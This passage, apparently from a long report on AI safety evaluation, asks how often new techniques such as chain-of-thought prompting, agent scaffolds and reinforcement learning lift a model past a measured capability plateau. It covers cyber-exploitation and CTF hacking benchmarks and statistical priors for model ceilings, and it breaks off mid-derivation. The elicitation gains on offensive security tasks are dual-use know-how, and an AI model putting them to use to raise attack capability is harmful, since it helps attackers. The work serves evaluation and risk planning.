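In a study published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it. The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

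Faster research is compatible with either explanation, because AI assistants could help a company refine an old technique or find a new one. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the study in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone could suggest one jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. A new technique might produce such a jump. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the single-jump explanation, because they show faster progress in general.

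Outsiders don't know enough about how companies trained these models to settle the question, but the evidence leans towards faster gains from the same broad technique. If so, Ge and colleagues mainly underestimated the gains available from reasoning. The arrival of reasoning itself is a clearer example of a regime change. They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, so even a sigmoid that fit base models perfectly would have missed most of the growth that followed.

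## How often have new techniques overturned a plateau?

The arrival of reasoning models is one regime change, and the evaluator can't estimate a rate from a single event. She would have to count the plateaus that new techniques overturned in a year and divide by the number that existed at the start of that year. Both counts depend on what qualifies, so it's best to set the criteria before looking at any cases.

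### A rule for counting

A case counts as an overturn if it meets four conditions:

- The model has the same weights before and after, or both versions come from the same base model.
- Someone measured a plateau or asserted a ceiling beforehand.
- The gain comes from a technique that has a name and that the earlier testers hadn't used.
- The new score is above the old one by clearly more than the measurement error.

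The first condition excludes gains from new base models, which account for much of AI progress but aren't evidence of headroom in an old model. The technique doesn't have to be newly invented, because a method can be in the literature for years before anyone tries it on a particular test. The plateau condition is the hardest to meet. An evaluator who tries once and gets 30% has no evidence that more of the same effort would fail to raise the score.

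### Eight candidates

The table applies the rule to eight cases in which the same model, or the same base model, scored higher with a different technique.

| Date | Model | Test | Technique | Before | After | Gain in log-odds | Plateau first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PaLM 540B | GSM8K | Chain-of-thought prompting | 17.9% | 56.9% | 1.80 | Yes |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | CyberSecEval 2, memory corruption | Naptime scaffold | 32% | 55% | 0.95 | Yes |
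| December 2024 | GPT-4o | InterCode-CTF | Scaffold with reasoning and planning | 51% | 93% | 2.55 | No |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | AIME 2024 | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 39.2% | 71.0% | 1.33 | No |
| March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | Modified reinforcement learning | 47% | 50% | 0.12 | No |
| 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | Reinforcement learning | 47.8% | 65.2% | 0.72 | Yes |
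| June 2026 | Six models | Humanity's Last Exam | Ten short attempts instead of one long one | 42% | 61% | 0.77 | Yes |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | Scaffold with OpenAI's context management | 62.7% | 99.9% | 6.4 | No |

Chain-of-thought prompting is probably the best-known case. An ordinary prompt shows the model a few example questions with their answers, then asks a new question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote out the working in eight such examples. PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, then solved more than three times as many of the school maths problems in GSM8K, and OpenAI's GPT-3 went from 15.6% to 46.9%. In preliminary experiments, the team had also tried using more ordinary examples, for instance 16 instead of 8, and found no significant gain. This is a plateau in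 the sense of the rule, although the same team measured and overturned it.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also describes a second flat curve, with model size on the horizontal axis, and cites Rae and colleagues (2021) for the finding that ordinary prompting often improves little on reasoning tasks as models grow. With ordinary prompts, PaLM scored 4.9% on GSM8K at 8 billion parameters, 9.6% at 62 billion and 17.9% at 540 billion. These scores look flat next to those with chain-of-thought, but each step up in size added 0.72 in log-odds. The curve is nearly straight on that scale, so there was no plateau to overturn.

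### Naptime and its baselines

Barnett and Thiergart's example of a failed upper bound, GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, is the closest match to the rule. Meta's benchmark gave a model the full source code of a program and asked for an input that would crash or exploit it. The model had to reply with only the input and could not write out any reasoning. Meta concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, published results for Naptime, a scaffold that let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt.

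The size of the gain depends a lot on the baseline. Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's prompt up to 20 times per task, which allows comparisons at equal numbers of attempts. They also added a tool that detects memory errors, which made crashes easier to reproduce, and removed a check in the test programs that had made some of the tasks much easier than intended. The table shows the effect on GPT-4 Turbo's results on the memory corruption tasks.

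| Baseline | Without Naptime | With Naptime, 20 attempts | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score, one attempt | 16% | 76% | 2.81 |
| 20 attempts with the error detector | 42% | 76% | 1.48 |
| 20 attempts, after removing the faulty check | 32% | 55% | 0.95 |

The gain in the last row is about a third of the gain in the first, but it is still enough to take the evaluator's model from 40% past 60%, which needs a gain of 0.81. The baseline in the last row was also flat, at 32% after both 10 and 20 attempts, so repeating Meta's prompt had stopped helping. Google's announcement compares 76% with 24%, which was the previous top score on these tasks, not GPT-4 Turbo's score.

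On the buffer overflow tasks, Glazunov and Brand expected scores from repeating Meta's prompt to level off around 50%. All the successes they saw with this method were partial, earning half marks for an input of about the right length. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 100%. A saturating curve could have fit the repeated attempts accurately and still put the ceiling at half the score the model could reach.

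Even so, Glazunov and Brand didn't conclude that the models were dangerous. They think these tools need substantial progress before they affect security researchers' daily work, partly because a real attacker has to find where to look in a large system. Naptime overturned a plateau on a benchmark, but it didn't refute Meta's view about real attacks.

### Low scores that were not plateaus

InterCode-CTF is a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reports a score of 95%, against 29% in an earlier Google DeepMind evaluation. The two scores come from different models. DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0, while the 95% comes from GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1-preview writing the plans. Without o1-preview, GPT-4o solved 79 of 85 tasks with five attempts at each. With a plain scaffold, it had solved 26 with one attempt and 43 with ten.

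The improvements were simple: the agent wrote down a thought before each action, made a plan, and had more turns and more preinstalled tools. Turtayev and colleagues call these approaches well known, so the low scores mostly reflect how little work earlier testers had done. Nobody had shown that GPT-4o's score had levelled off, and the rise from 26 to 43 tasks with extra attempts suggests it hadn't. The case therefore fails the rule despite its large gain. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. When the researchers told an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, it got nine right, though seven of those may have been easy. They couldn't determine whether the models had seen the answers, but they think most of the improvement is genuine.

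DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the reinforcement learning case that most resembles the evaluator's untried second technique. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the base model of DeepSeek-V3 using fixed rules that rewarded the right answer in the right format, and gave it no examples of reasoning to imitate. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% when its most common answer over many attempts was counted.

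Measuring from 15.6%, the score at which this training started, overstates its advantage over other techniques. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3 after its ordinary further training, and the gain in log-odds from that score is 1.33 instead of 2.58. The model DeepSeek-R1, a later version that also used a small amount of human-designed data, scored 79.8%. These are large gains from the same base model, but 39.2% is a single score, not a measured plateau.

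*DAPO* (2025) shows how much the choice of baseline matters when a technique improves in small steps. It first trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a plain version of the same kind of reinforcement learning, which reached 30% on AIME 2024. Adding five modifications one at a time raised the score to 36%, 38%, 41%, 42% and 50%. If 30% was the plateau, the gain is 0.85 in log-odds and looks like an overturn. But DeepSeek's own method had already reached 47% with the same base model, and the three-point gain over that is about one problem in a set of 30. It's also unclear whether to count the modifications as five new techniques, one, or none.

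### Cases from 2026

Two of the 2026 cases are already familiar: Lim and colleagues' switch to reinforcement learning on GSM8K, and McFadyen and colleagues' ten short attempts on Humanity's Last Exam. Both meet the plateau condition because each team measured the flat curve itself.

The last case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models. There was no earlier plateau, so the case shows only how much a score can depend on the scaffold. The gain of 6.4 in log-odds is hard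 to interpret because log-odds grow very quickly near 100%. A higher score of 99% instead of 99.9% would have made the gain 4.1.

### How the count shrinks

Seven of the eight gains are clear. The exception is *DAPO*'s, which is measured against DeepSeek's earlier result. Four of the seven followed a measured plateau, and of those four, only chain-of-thought and Naptime reach the evaluator's 0.81. Only Naptime also contradicts a claim that a different group published about the same model.

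None of the eight cases quite matches the one evaluators worry about, in which one team publishes a flat effort curve and another team later beats it on the same weights. In METR's 2024 experiment on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI's further training had already beaten the untuned model's curve before METR measured it. A reasonable person could therefore report seven, four, two, one or no overturns from these cases. The count depends heavily on whether a plateau is required. Most published work leaves out that requirement, because a team introducing a new technique has little reason to exhaust the old one first.

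### Plateaus that held

To estimate a rate, the evaluator also needs to count the attempts that failed, which papers usually mention only in passing. With four InterCode-CTF tasks left unsolved, Turtayev and colleagues tried Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of action at once and keeps the most promising. It didn't improve on their best scaffold. In another case, the gain from METR's scaffolds for GPT-4 wasn't statistically significant.

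Chain-of-thought has the most useful record of failures because Wei and colleagues tested the same prompts so widely. In their main comparison, they tested five models on five sets of maths problems. The technique raised 24 of the 25 scores, but only seven gains reached 0.81 in log-odds, all on GSM8K or MAWPS, another collection of school maths problems. PaLM 540B gained only 0.09 on one of the other sets. The prompts often lowered smaller models' scores. PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version fell from 4.9% to 4.1% on GSM8K, because small models tended to write fluent but illogical reasoning.

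They also tried three variations on the prompt with their largest models. One asked for an equation before the answer, another had the model print a row of dots to use the same amount of computing, and a third put the reasoning after the answer. None helped much on GSM8K. An evaluator who had tried only these three would have had decent evidence of a plateau.

Naptime also didn't help every model. On the corrected memory corruption tasks with 20 attempts, it raised the scores of GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 by more than 0.81 in log-odds, but GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 32% to 39%, or about 0.3 in log-odds. The smaller models had trouble chaining tools together. A small change to the prompt can reverse a failure like this. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% on the buffer overflow tasks with Naptime, and as much as 72% after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it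 to find and exploit a vulnerability.

Sometimes the result depends on who writes the prompt. Two of the chain-of-thought researchers tried and failed to write prompts that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. If only the first two had worked on it, the model would have appeared unable to do the task.

### How large the successful gains are

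The largest collection of successes is the survey *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). It analyses fourteen "post-training enhancements", including tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and extra training data.

Davidson and colleagues convert gains into training compute so they can compare them across tests. If a model trained with compute C scores p on a test, and the technique raises its score to p\*, they estimate C′, the compute it would take to train a model that scores p\* without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the technique improves the score on that test as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would.

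They ran no experiments, and published results rarely include a model trained with exactly C′, but they can often find a lower bound for it. If a small model with the technique beats a larger one without it, then C′ must be more than the larger model's compute. For example, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored 29.9% on GSM8K with chain-of-thought, while the 540-billion version scored 17.9% without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 9 times as much compute, and the gain must be more than that.

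Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance as much as a more than 5-fold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than 20-fold increase, matching the range AISI cites. Further training to use a technique typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, though running the model sometimes took 100 times as much compute as before. The gains were often limited to certain tasks. Toolformer, a model trained to use tools, beat GPT-3 on maths and factual questions even though GPT-3 was trained with roughly 20 times as much compute. It hardly improved on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

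A bound of 9 could be far too low. PaLM's ordinary score rose by 0.72 in log-odds for every ninefold increase in size, and at that pace it would take about 200 times the compute to match chain-of-thought. But such extrapolations are unreliable. When Davidson and colleagues fitted straight lines for Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on science and maths, they got gains equivalent to as much as 1.2 million times the compute, and considered some of the figures implausible. If extra compute barely improves a score, any technique that adds a few points will appear equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. The measure is therefore least reliable on tests with flat scaling curves, which look most like plateaus.

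Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers may choose tests that favor their techniques and compare them with weak baselines. In one of their examples, a model trained on its own solutions to coding puzzles improved as much as if it had used more than 22 times the compute, but the baseline model had no extra training for coding. They also found smaller gains from chain-of-thought in more recent models than in PaLM.

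The survey is good evidence about how much a technique adds when it works, but it can't show how often techniques work. Suppose researchers try 100 techniques on some plateau, 10 of them work, and those 10 become papers. Every technique in a survey of those papers would have worked, whether researchers had tried 20 or 1,000.

One of the examples, the program-writing system AlphaCode, does include techniques that failed. As six techniques were added one after another to a model with a billion parameters, its success rate went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the six lowered the score slightly. Together, the six raised it by 0.66 in log-odds, less than the evaluator's 0.81.

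### Advances in other technologies

Other technologies have longer records, which might let us measure the number of advances against the total time observed. The most direct attempt is *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026), which uses about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. It follows 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and counts 270 advances in 2,449 capability-years, a rate of 11% a year.

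This figure doesn't transfer directly to elicitation, because an advance in their study isn't necessarily a new technique. For each capability and year, they take the value that only the best 1% of products exceed, and keep the highest value reached so far as the frontier. An advance is a rise of more than about 26% in that frontier since the last year with enough data. It could come from a new design or from a better version of the old one, and the study doesn't distinguish them. The threshold is also low for the evaluator's purposes. A 26% increase in the odds of success would take her model from 40% to about 46%, while reaching 60% requires an increase of 125%.

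The choice of capabilities pushes the rate up, because a capability had to improve by at least 41% over the whole record to enter the sample. Parts whose specifications never changed much are therefore missing. Gaps in the data also affect the rate, because a gain that built up over several years can appear as one advance.

The study supports the idea that progress often comes in steps. In a hand-picked set of 29 capabilities, 49 of 63 periods of advance lasted a single observed year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the gain on average. Part of this pattern comes from the method, which defines the frontier as the best value so far, so it stays flat until something beats it.

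M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict in which years the advances would come. A model that used only the frontier's own history made better forecasts in 15 of 19 test years than one that also used 20 indicators about the products and manufacturers on the market.

Older research describes a similar pattern but doesn't give a usable rate. M'Hamdi and Jeong cite a study of 14 technologies by Sood and Tellis (2005), which found that performance rose in steps with little improvement between them, instead of following one S-curve. They also cite Anderson and Tushman (1990), who describe a cycle in which a breakthrough sets off competition between designs, one design wins, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. In this account, the plateau reflects the limits of the winning design, much as a technique ceiling reflects the limits of one technique. Replacements can also stop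 coming, as they did for the airspeed record, so a history of overturned plateaus doesn't guarantee that the next one will be overturned.

Jumps like these are compatible with steady progress overall. Shah and colleagues base their safety planning on "approximate continuity", the assumption that AI's general abilities won't jump far while inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. They could accept all eight candidates in the table, since each is a jump by one model on one test. On InterCode-CTF, o1-preview solved 49 tasks in one attempt with the plain scaffold, compared with 26 for GPT-4o, so newer models were already doing better when the improved scaffold raised the older model's score. The assumption may hold at the frontier, but it gives an evaluator little reassurance about how much a new technique could improve a model she has already tested.

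### A yearly rate

There seems to be no published rate for plateaus in AI, so any figure requires some guesswork. One approach is to split it into two parts:

- the share of plateaus that someone attacks in a given year with a substantially different technique
- the share of those attacks that gain at least 0.81 in log-odds

The studies that tried one technique on several models give rough success rates. Chain-of-thought succeeded in 7 of 25 pairs (28%), and Naptime succeeded with 3 of 4 models (75%) on the corrected memory corruption tasks.

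The share of plateaus that get a serious attempt each year is mostly a guess. A prominent public benchmark can attract one within months, as Meta's did, while a private test suite for an old model may never attract one. If between a third and two-thirds of plateaus get one each year, new techniques overturn between 9% (a third of 28%) and 50% (two-thirds of 75%) of plateaus a year. A range of 10% to 50% is about as precise as this evidence allows. The rate for electronic components is near the bottom of that range, but it doesn't confirm the estimate, because the two rates measure different things.

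This range could be too high for several reasons. The most obvious is reporting bias. Chain-of-thought and Naptime are well known because they worked, and a typical new idea probably succeeds less often. The techniques' developers also chose the tests. Wei and colleagues had the impression that chain-of-thought helps most on hard problems with many steps, with large models and where the scaling curve is flat, but they formed it after seeing the results, so it may not hold elsewhere.

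Some baselines were also much weaker than the evaluator's. Meta's prompt left no room for reasoning, whereas she has spent forty days on her scaffold. Some gains can also happen only once. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this may be true of taking the most common of many answers, because there may not be a much better way to choose one. An evaluator whose scaffold already does this can't gain from it again.

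Other factors could make the range too low. It assumes at most one serious attempt per plateau per year, but several techniques may arrive in that time, and people can combine them. The record also leaves out many successes, not just failures to overturn a plateau. Researchers tend to move on to newer models, so they may never learn what an old one could have done. Companies keep some methods private, and criminals don't publish theirs.

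The rule leaves out some of the largest gains because nobody had recorded a plateau before them. The clearest example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was made by applying reinforcement learning to an existing base model, the technique that the evaluator hasn't tried.

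## Can a wider prior on the ceiling repair the forecast?

A rate of 10% to 50% a year is a rough estimate, but it is far more sensible than the near-zero chance the evaluator would get by treating 40% as the model's limit. She could instead keep 40% as the ceiling for her scaffold and add a second probability distribution for how far another technique might exceed it.

The model ceiling C* can't be lower than the scaffold's ceiling, so the difference between them is zero or positive. A convenient choice for it is the half-normal distribution, which is a normal distribution centred on zero with the minus signs dropped. Its only setting is the scale s, the standard deviation of the original normal distribution. The scaffold's ceiling is −0.41 in log-odds, so

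log-odds of C* = −0.41 + |z|, where z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

Reaching 60% takes a shift of 0.81. If s is 0.5, that is 1.62 standard deviations, and 5.2% of a normal distribution lies above that point. Ignoring the sign of the shift adds the lower tail, so the chance is about 10%.

| Scale s | Median model ceiling | Ceiling with a 5% chance of being exceeded | Chance that C* is at least 60% |
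|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 64% | 10% |
| 1 | 57% | 83% | 42% |
| 2 | 72% | 97% | 69% |

Her forty days of data supply the starting point of 40%, but they can't correct a bad choice of s, although they could correct a prior on the scaffold's own score. For example, the software in *Knowing When to Stop* starts with a normal prior on the log-odds of a model's score, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 10 to 20 test items typically override it.

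The evaluator could also assign some probability to her scaffold already being the best technique. If she assigns 30%, the 42% in the table falls to 29%.

A wider prior can help only if it is on the right quantity. In their two-part model of METR's data, Ge and colleagues gave every sigmoid parameter a wide normal prior with a standard deviation of 10. This allowed for many possible ceilings on the two parts, but not for a third part.

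Some developers already leave room for later techniques without explaining how much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework 25% for how it accounts for improvements after training. That framework mentions a "safety buffer", which the developer may revisit if progress is fast. The review recommends that the developer describe the techniques it considered and any forecasts behind the buffer's size.

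### Choosing the scale

Sandberg and colleagues advise treating an early estimate as a lower bound when a single curve hasn't reached its inflection, and they would reverse that advice for a process whose damping sets in quickly. The evaluator's 40% is a lower bound for a different reason, which is that C* is a maximum over techniques. But a lower bound alone doesn't give her a probability for 60%.

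She could get one from their scale-free prior, which puts the median at twice the current value. If the chance that the ceiling exceeds x is 40%/x, the chance of reaching 60% is two in three. Unfortunately, this prior also puts a 40% chance on ceilings above 100%. Discarding those and rescaling the rest gives, for a current score y,

P(C* ≥ x) = [y/(1 − y)] / [x/(1 − x)],

which is the odds of success now divided by the odds at x. For 40% and 60% this is 0.67/1.5, or 44%. The median is now the score at which the odds have doubled, 57%.

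This is close to the half-normal result for a scale of 1, but the agreement means little because the answer depends on which quantity she treats as scale-free. If she applied the same rule to the average number of attempts per failure, which is 1.67 now and would be 2.5 at a success rate of 60%, the chance would be 1.67/2.5, or 67%. Sandberg and colleagues add that a sigmoid is near zero or near its ceiling most of the time, so a forecaster is unlikely to find it halfway up.

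Setting the prior's scale from past gains is less arbitrary. The best-fitting half-normal scale is the root mean square of the gains. Four of the eight cases in the last section followed a measured plateau, with gains of 1.80, 0.95, 0.72 and 0.77. These give a scale of 1.15 and a 48% chance of reaching 60%. Adding GPT-6 Astra's inflated gain of 6.4 would raise the scale to 3.0.

All four are successes, so a scale of 1.15 is probably too high for a typical attempt. A half-normal distribution with s = 0.75 matches chain-of-thought's 7 large gains in 25 comparisons. The evaluator could defend any scale from 0.75 to 1.15, which puts the chance of a large gain between 28% and 48%.

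Experts could supply the number instead. The manual for MOGP Emulator, a statistics package, recommends in its *Discussion* of expert assessment asking how each possible improvement to a model would change its output, and documenting the answers as carefully as any other part of the work. For elicitation, the experts would list techniques that nobody has tried on the model and estimate the gain from each. If they named three and gave each an independent 15% chance of reaching 60%, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would reach it. Adding a 10% chance that a technique missing from the list would reach it raises the total to 45%. The total would be lower if the three were likely to fail together.

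### Discrepancy terms

Engineers have a similar problem when they fit a simulation to measurements and know that the simulation is imperfect. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that has become standard, and tried it on data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. They write each measurement as

measurement = simulation(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise,

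where x stands for the conditions, θ for the unknown parameters and δ for the model discrepancy, the amount by which even the best-fitting simulation is wrong. They give δ a prior of its own and estimate it together with θ. Without δ, as *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains, the fit forces θ to absorb the simulation's errors.

O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, illustrates this with a machine that turns effort x into work. The model of the machine is a straight line, βx, with a true β of 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and produces 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). O'Hagan fitted the line to simulated measurements of the machine with x between 0.1 and 4. With 11 measurements, the estimate of β was 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91, it was 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012, which put the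 true value more than six standard deviations away. Unlimited data would give 0.565. More data would likewise make an evaluator who mistakes C₁ for C* more confident in the wrong value.

Adding a discrepancy term, δ, made the estimate of β much less certain. The estimate still missed the true value, but extra data no longer made it worse. Predictions inside the range of the data were good and improved as the data grew. Outside that range, at an effort of 6, more data didn't help, and predictions got worse at larger efforts. The intervals there were wide, but O'Hagan warns that they may still not be wide enough. The data give no information about δ outside their range, and for any value of θ some δ makes the simulation match reality perfectly.

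Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), who studied the same machine in more detail, recovered the true β only when they gave δ a realistic prior. Such a prior can specify that δ is zero at zero effort and then becomes increasingly negative, because friction only reduces the work. The evaluator similarly knows that another technique can only raise the model ceiling, and the half-normal shift is in effect a discrepancy term with that constraint built in. But she has no equivalent of friction from which to judge how large the shift should be.

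Accurate prediction far outside the data is possible with stronger assumptions. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, divide the discrepancy into three parts: one that remains even when the parameters are right, one proportional to the error in the parameters, and a remainder. To separate them, they fix the average of the first part over chosen regions in advance, setting it to zero if nothing better is known. They report accurate predictions for the mirrors used in chip-making at temperatures far above those in their data. But a mirror's physical parameters stay the same at higher temperatures, whereas the evaluator has no reason to think that reinforcement learning shares her scaffold's parameters.

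### How long has the plateau lasted?

The evaluator could ask how soon a new technique will arrive instead of how far it might go. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post offers a rule, which he calls Lindy's law, for someone who knows only how old a process is. The rule is that the process will last about as long again as it already has. A geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago may well erupt within the hour, while one that last erupted 100,000 years ago almost certainly won't.

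He applies the rule to the growth of AI capabilities. Counting from 2019, the trend had lasted seven years, and he puts the chance that it ends within another two at 22%, assuming a Pareto distribution. If a process has lasted t, the chance that it ends within a further time h is

h/(t + h),

which for two and seven years is 2/9. Counting from 2017, when he says the improvement had clearly begun, would give 2/11, or 18%. "About as long again" has to mean the median here. Under this formula very long survivals are common enough that the average remaining time is infinite.

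The rule gives a plateau that has lasted six months a 50% chance of breaking within the next six months, and one that has lasted two years a 20% chance. The evaluator's scores had nearly stopped rising by day 20, so on day 40 her plateau was about 20 days old, and the rule puts the chance of a break in the next 180 days at 180/200, or 90%. But a break can be too small to matter. Only two of the four gains that followed a measured plateau reached 0.81, which would lower her figure to about 45%.

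The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in 1993 and applied it to the Berlin Wall, Broadway plays and the human species. He reasoned that someone who observes a thing at a random moment is as likely to see it in the first half of its life as in the second. The physicist Carlton Caves objects that this is true only while the observer doesn't know the thing's age. About half the people at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give each of them a 50% chance of living to twice their age. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, gives the example of a woman at her fiftieth birthday party, who by Gott's rule has a one-in-two chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

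According to Caves, the age of a thing rules out every total lifetime shorter than that age and leaves the relative chances of the longer ones unchanged. The forecast of the remaining time therefore comes entirely from the prior, as does the evaluator's forecast of the ceiling. His follow-up, *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008), shows that Gott's formula requires a prior in which the chance of a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T², which has no typical lifetime built in. To test Gott's confidence in the rule, Caves had offered him 2:1 odds on six dogs, all more than ten years old, betting $1,000 on each that it wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

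Caves and Alexander disagree less than this suggests. Caves accepts the formula as the best available when nobody can identify a time scale, and Alexander recommends it only "in conditions of true ignorance". Both would probably advise the evaluator to look for a time scale first.

Another of Caves's examples is the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 hadn't won baseball's World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, while assuming that each of the 30 teams was equally likely to win each year gave 26%. They won in 2005. One title is weak evidence for the higher estimate, but the number of teams is plainly relevant and Gott's rule doesn't use it. For a plateau, the relevant information is how many people are trying to break it and how often such attempts work.

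An extreme case is a process, such as the decay of an excited atom, that is equally likely to end at any moment regardless of its age. If plateaus behaved this way, the last section's 10% to 50% annual chance of a break would mean a 5% to 29% chance in any six months, well below the 50% the Lindy rule gives for a six-month-old plateau.

The rule also assumes that nothing is special about the moment of observation, but an evaluator who stops working once the curve is flat always observes her plateau near its start. This makes the 90% particularly unreliable. If she had waited another month before applying the rule, the figure would have fallen to 78% with no new evidence.

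A plateau's age carries some information if some plateaus are harder to break than others, because the easier ones tend to break first. This holds only if people have been trying to break them.

### When a prior is too wide to use

An evaluator can avoid underestimating a model by assuming that it could score 100%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) fits ceilings to the results of searching for better prompts, and describes each ceiling as the limit of further draws from the same search. On tests with fixed answers, it gives the upper bound over all possible prompts as "vacuously 1.0", presumably because a prompt could simply contain the answers. A developer who adopted that bound would treat every model as dangerous, so testing them would be pointless.

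A wide prior on the shift is less extreme and still allows some models to pass. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance that the model ceiling is at least 60%. On the evaluator's suite of 200 tasks, a model could pass with a plateau of up to 72 solved tasks if the prior's scale is 0.5, and up to 34 if it is 1. With a scale of 2, the limit is 5 tasks, so almost any competent model would fail. Her model solved 80, so it fails in all three cases.

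Scoring a prior against past cases is one way to check whether it is too wide. A common method is the logarithmic score, in which the forecaster's penalty for each case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Chain-of-thought and Naptime together provide 29 comparisons between an old technique and a new one, and in 10 of them the gain was at least 0.81.

| Forecast for each case | Chance given to a gain of 0.81 | Average penalty |
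|---|---|---|
| Old ceiling taken as the limit | 1 in 10⁸⁰ | More than 60 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 10% | 0.85 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 42% | 0.66 |
| Half-normal, scale 2 | 69% | 0.89 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.69 |

Taking the old ceiling as the limit is by far the worst forecast. But a prior scale of 2 does worse than a coin toss, and slightly worse than a scale of 0.5, because it too often predicts large gains that didn't happen.

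This is a demonstration more than a real test. The 29 comparisons have the reporting bias described in the last section, and not all began with a measured plateau. Each involved a single technique, so a failure doesn't show that the model's ceiling is low. A proper test would start from a list of plateaus, set a deadline for each, and record the best score anyone reached by then with any technique. The forecaster would have to choose the scale before seeing the results, and should score the size of each gain as well as whether it passed 0.81.

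Choosing the right scale also matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose adding extra safeguards to a model means a loss of one unit, and releasing it without them means a loss of L units if someone brings it to 60%. The safeguards are worth adding if the chance of reaching 60% is greater than 1/L. With L at 20, the threshold is 5%, and the developer should add them at any of the three scales. With L at 5, the threshold is 20%, and the developer should add them if the scale is 1 or 2 but not if it is 0.5. Once L is above about ten, all three scales lead to the same decision for this model.

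A developer also has to count the harm from false alarms. If the scale is 1 and a developer restricts 100 models like this one, 58 of them would never have reached 60%. Those restrictions also harm some legitimate users, such as the security testers whom GPT-5.6 Sol mostly refused. If safeguards are easy to apply and affect few people, a developer can accept a wide prior and many false alarms. If it would have to withhold the model entirely, it has much more reason to find out whether another technique reaches 60%.

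## Can the arrival of new techniques be modelled?

The half-normal prior gives the probability that some technique beats the scaffold, but not when. A developer who plans to test again in six months wants to know how likely this is to happen before then. One way to estimate that is to treat new techniques as arriving at random times, each with a gain of random size, where a technique arrives when someone first applies it to the model in question. An arrival model also gives a probability for the kind of breakthrough that Ge and colleagues' forecast depended on.

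### A rate and a size

The simplest model of random arrivals is the Poisson process. Suppose each day has a chance r/365 of bringing a new technique, whatever happened on earlier days, so that r arrive per year on average. With r = 1, the chance that none arrives in half a year is (1 − 1/365)^182.5, or about 61%. As the time steps shrink from days toward zero, the chance of no arrivals in h years approaches e^(−rh), and the chance of exactly k arrivals approaches e^(−rh)(rh)^k/k!.

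*When games meet reality* (2012) uses this process to model Zynga's launches of new games and lists three properties that a forecaster can check against data: the rate is constant, the gaps between events are independent, and the gaps follow an exponential distribution. Under this process, how long a plateau has lasted doesn't help predict when the next technique will arrive, as with the decaying atom in the last section.

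In a compound Poisson process, each arrival also brings a gain of random size. Let d be the gap to close, which is 0.81 in log-odds for the evaluator, and let q be the chance that a single gain is at least d. If k techniques arrive, the chance that all of them fall short is (1 − q)^k. Averaging this over k gives

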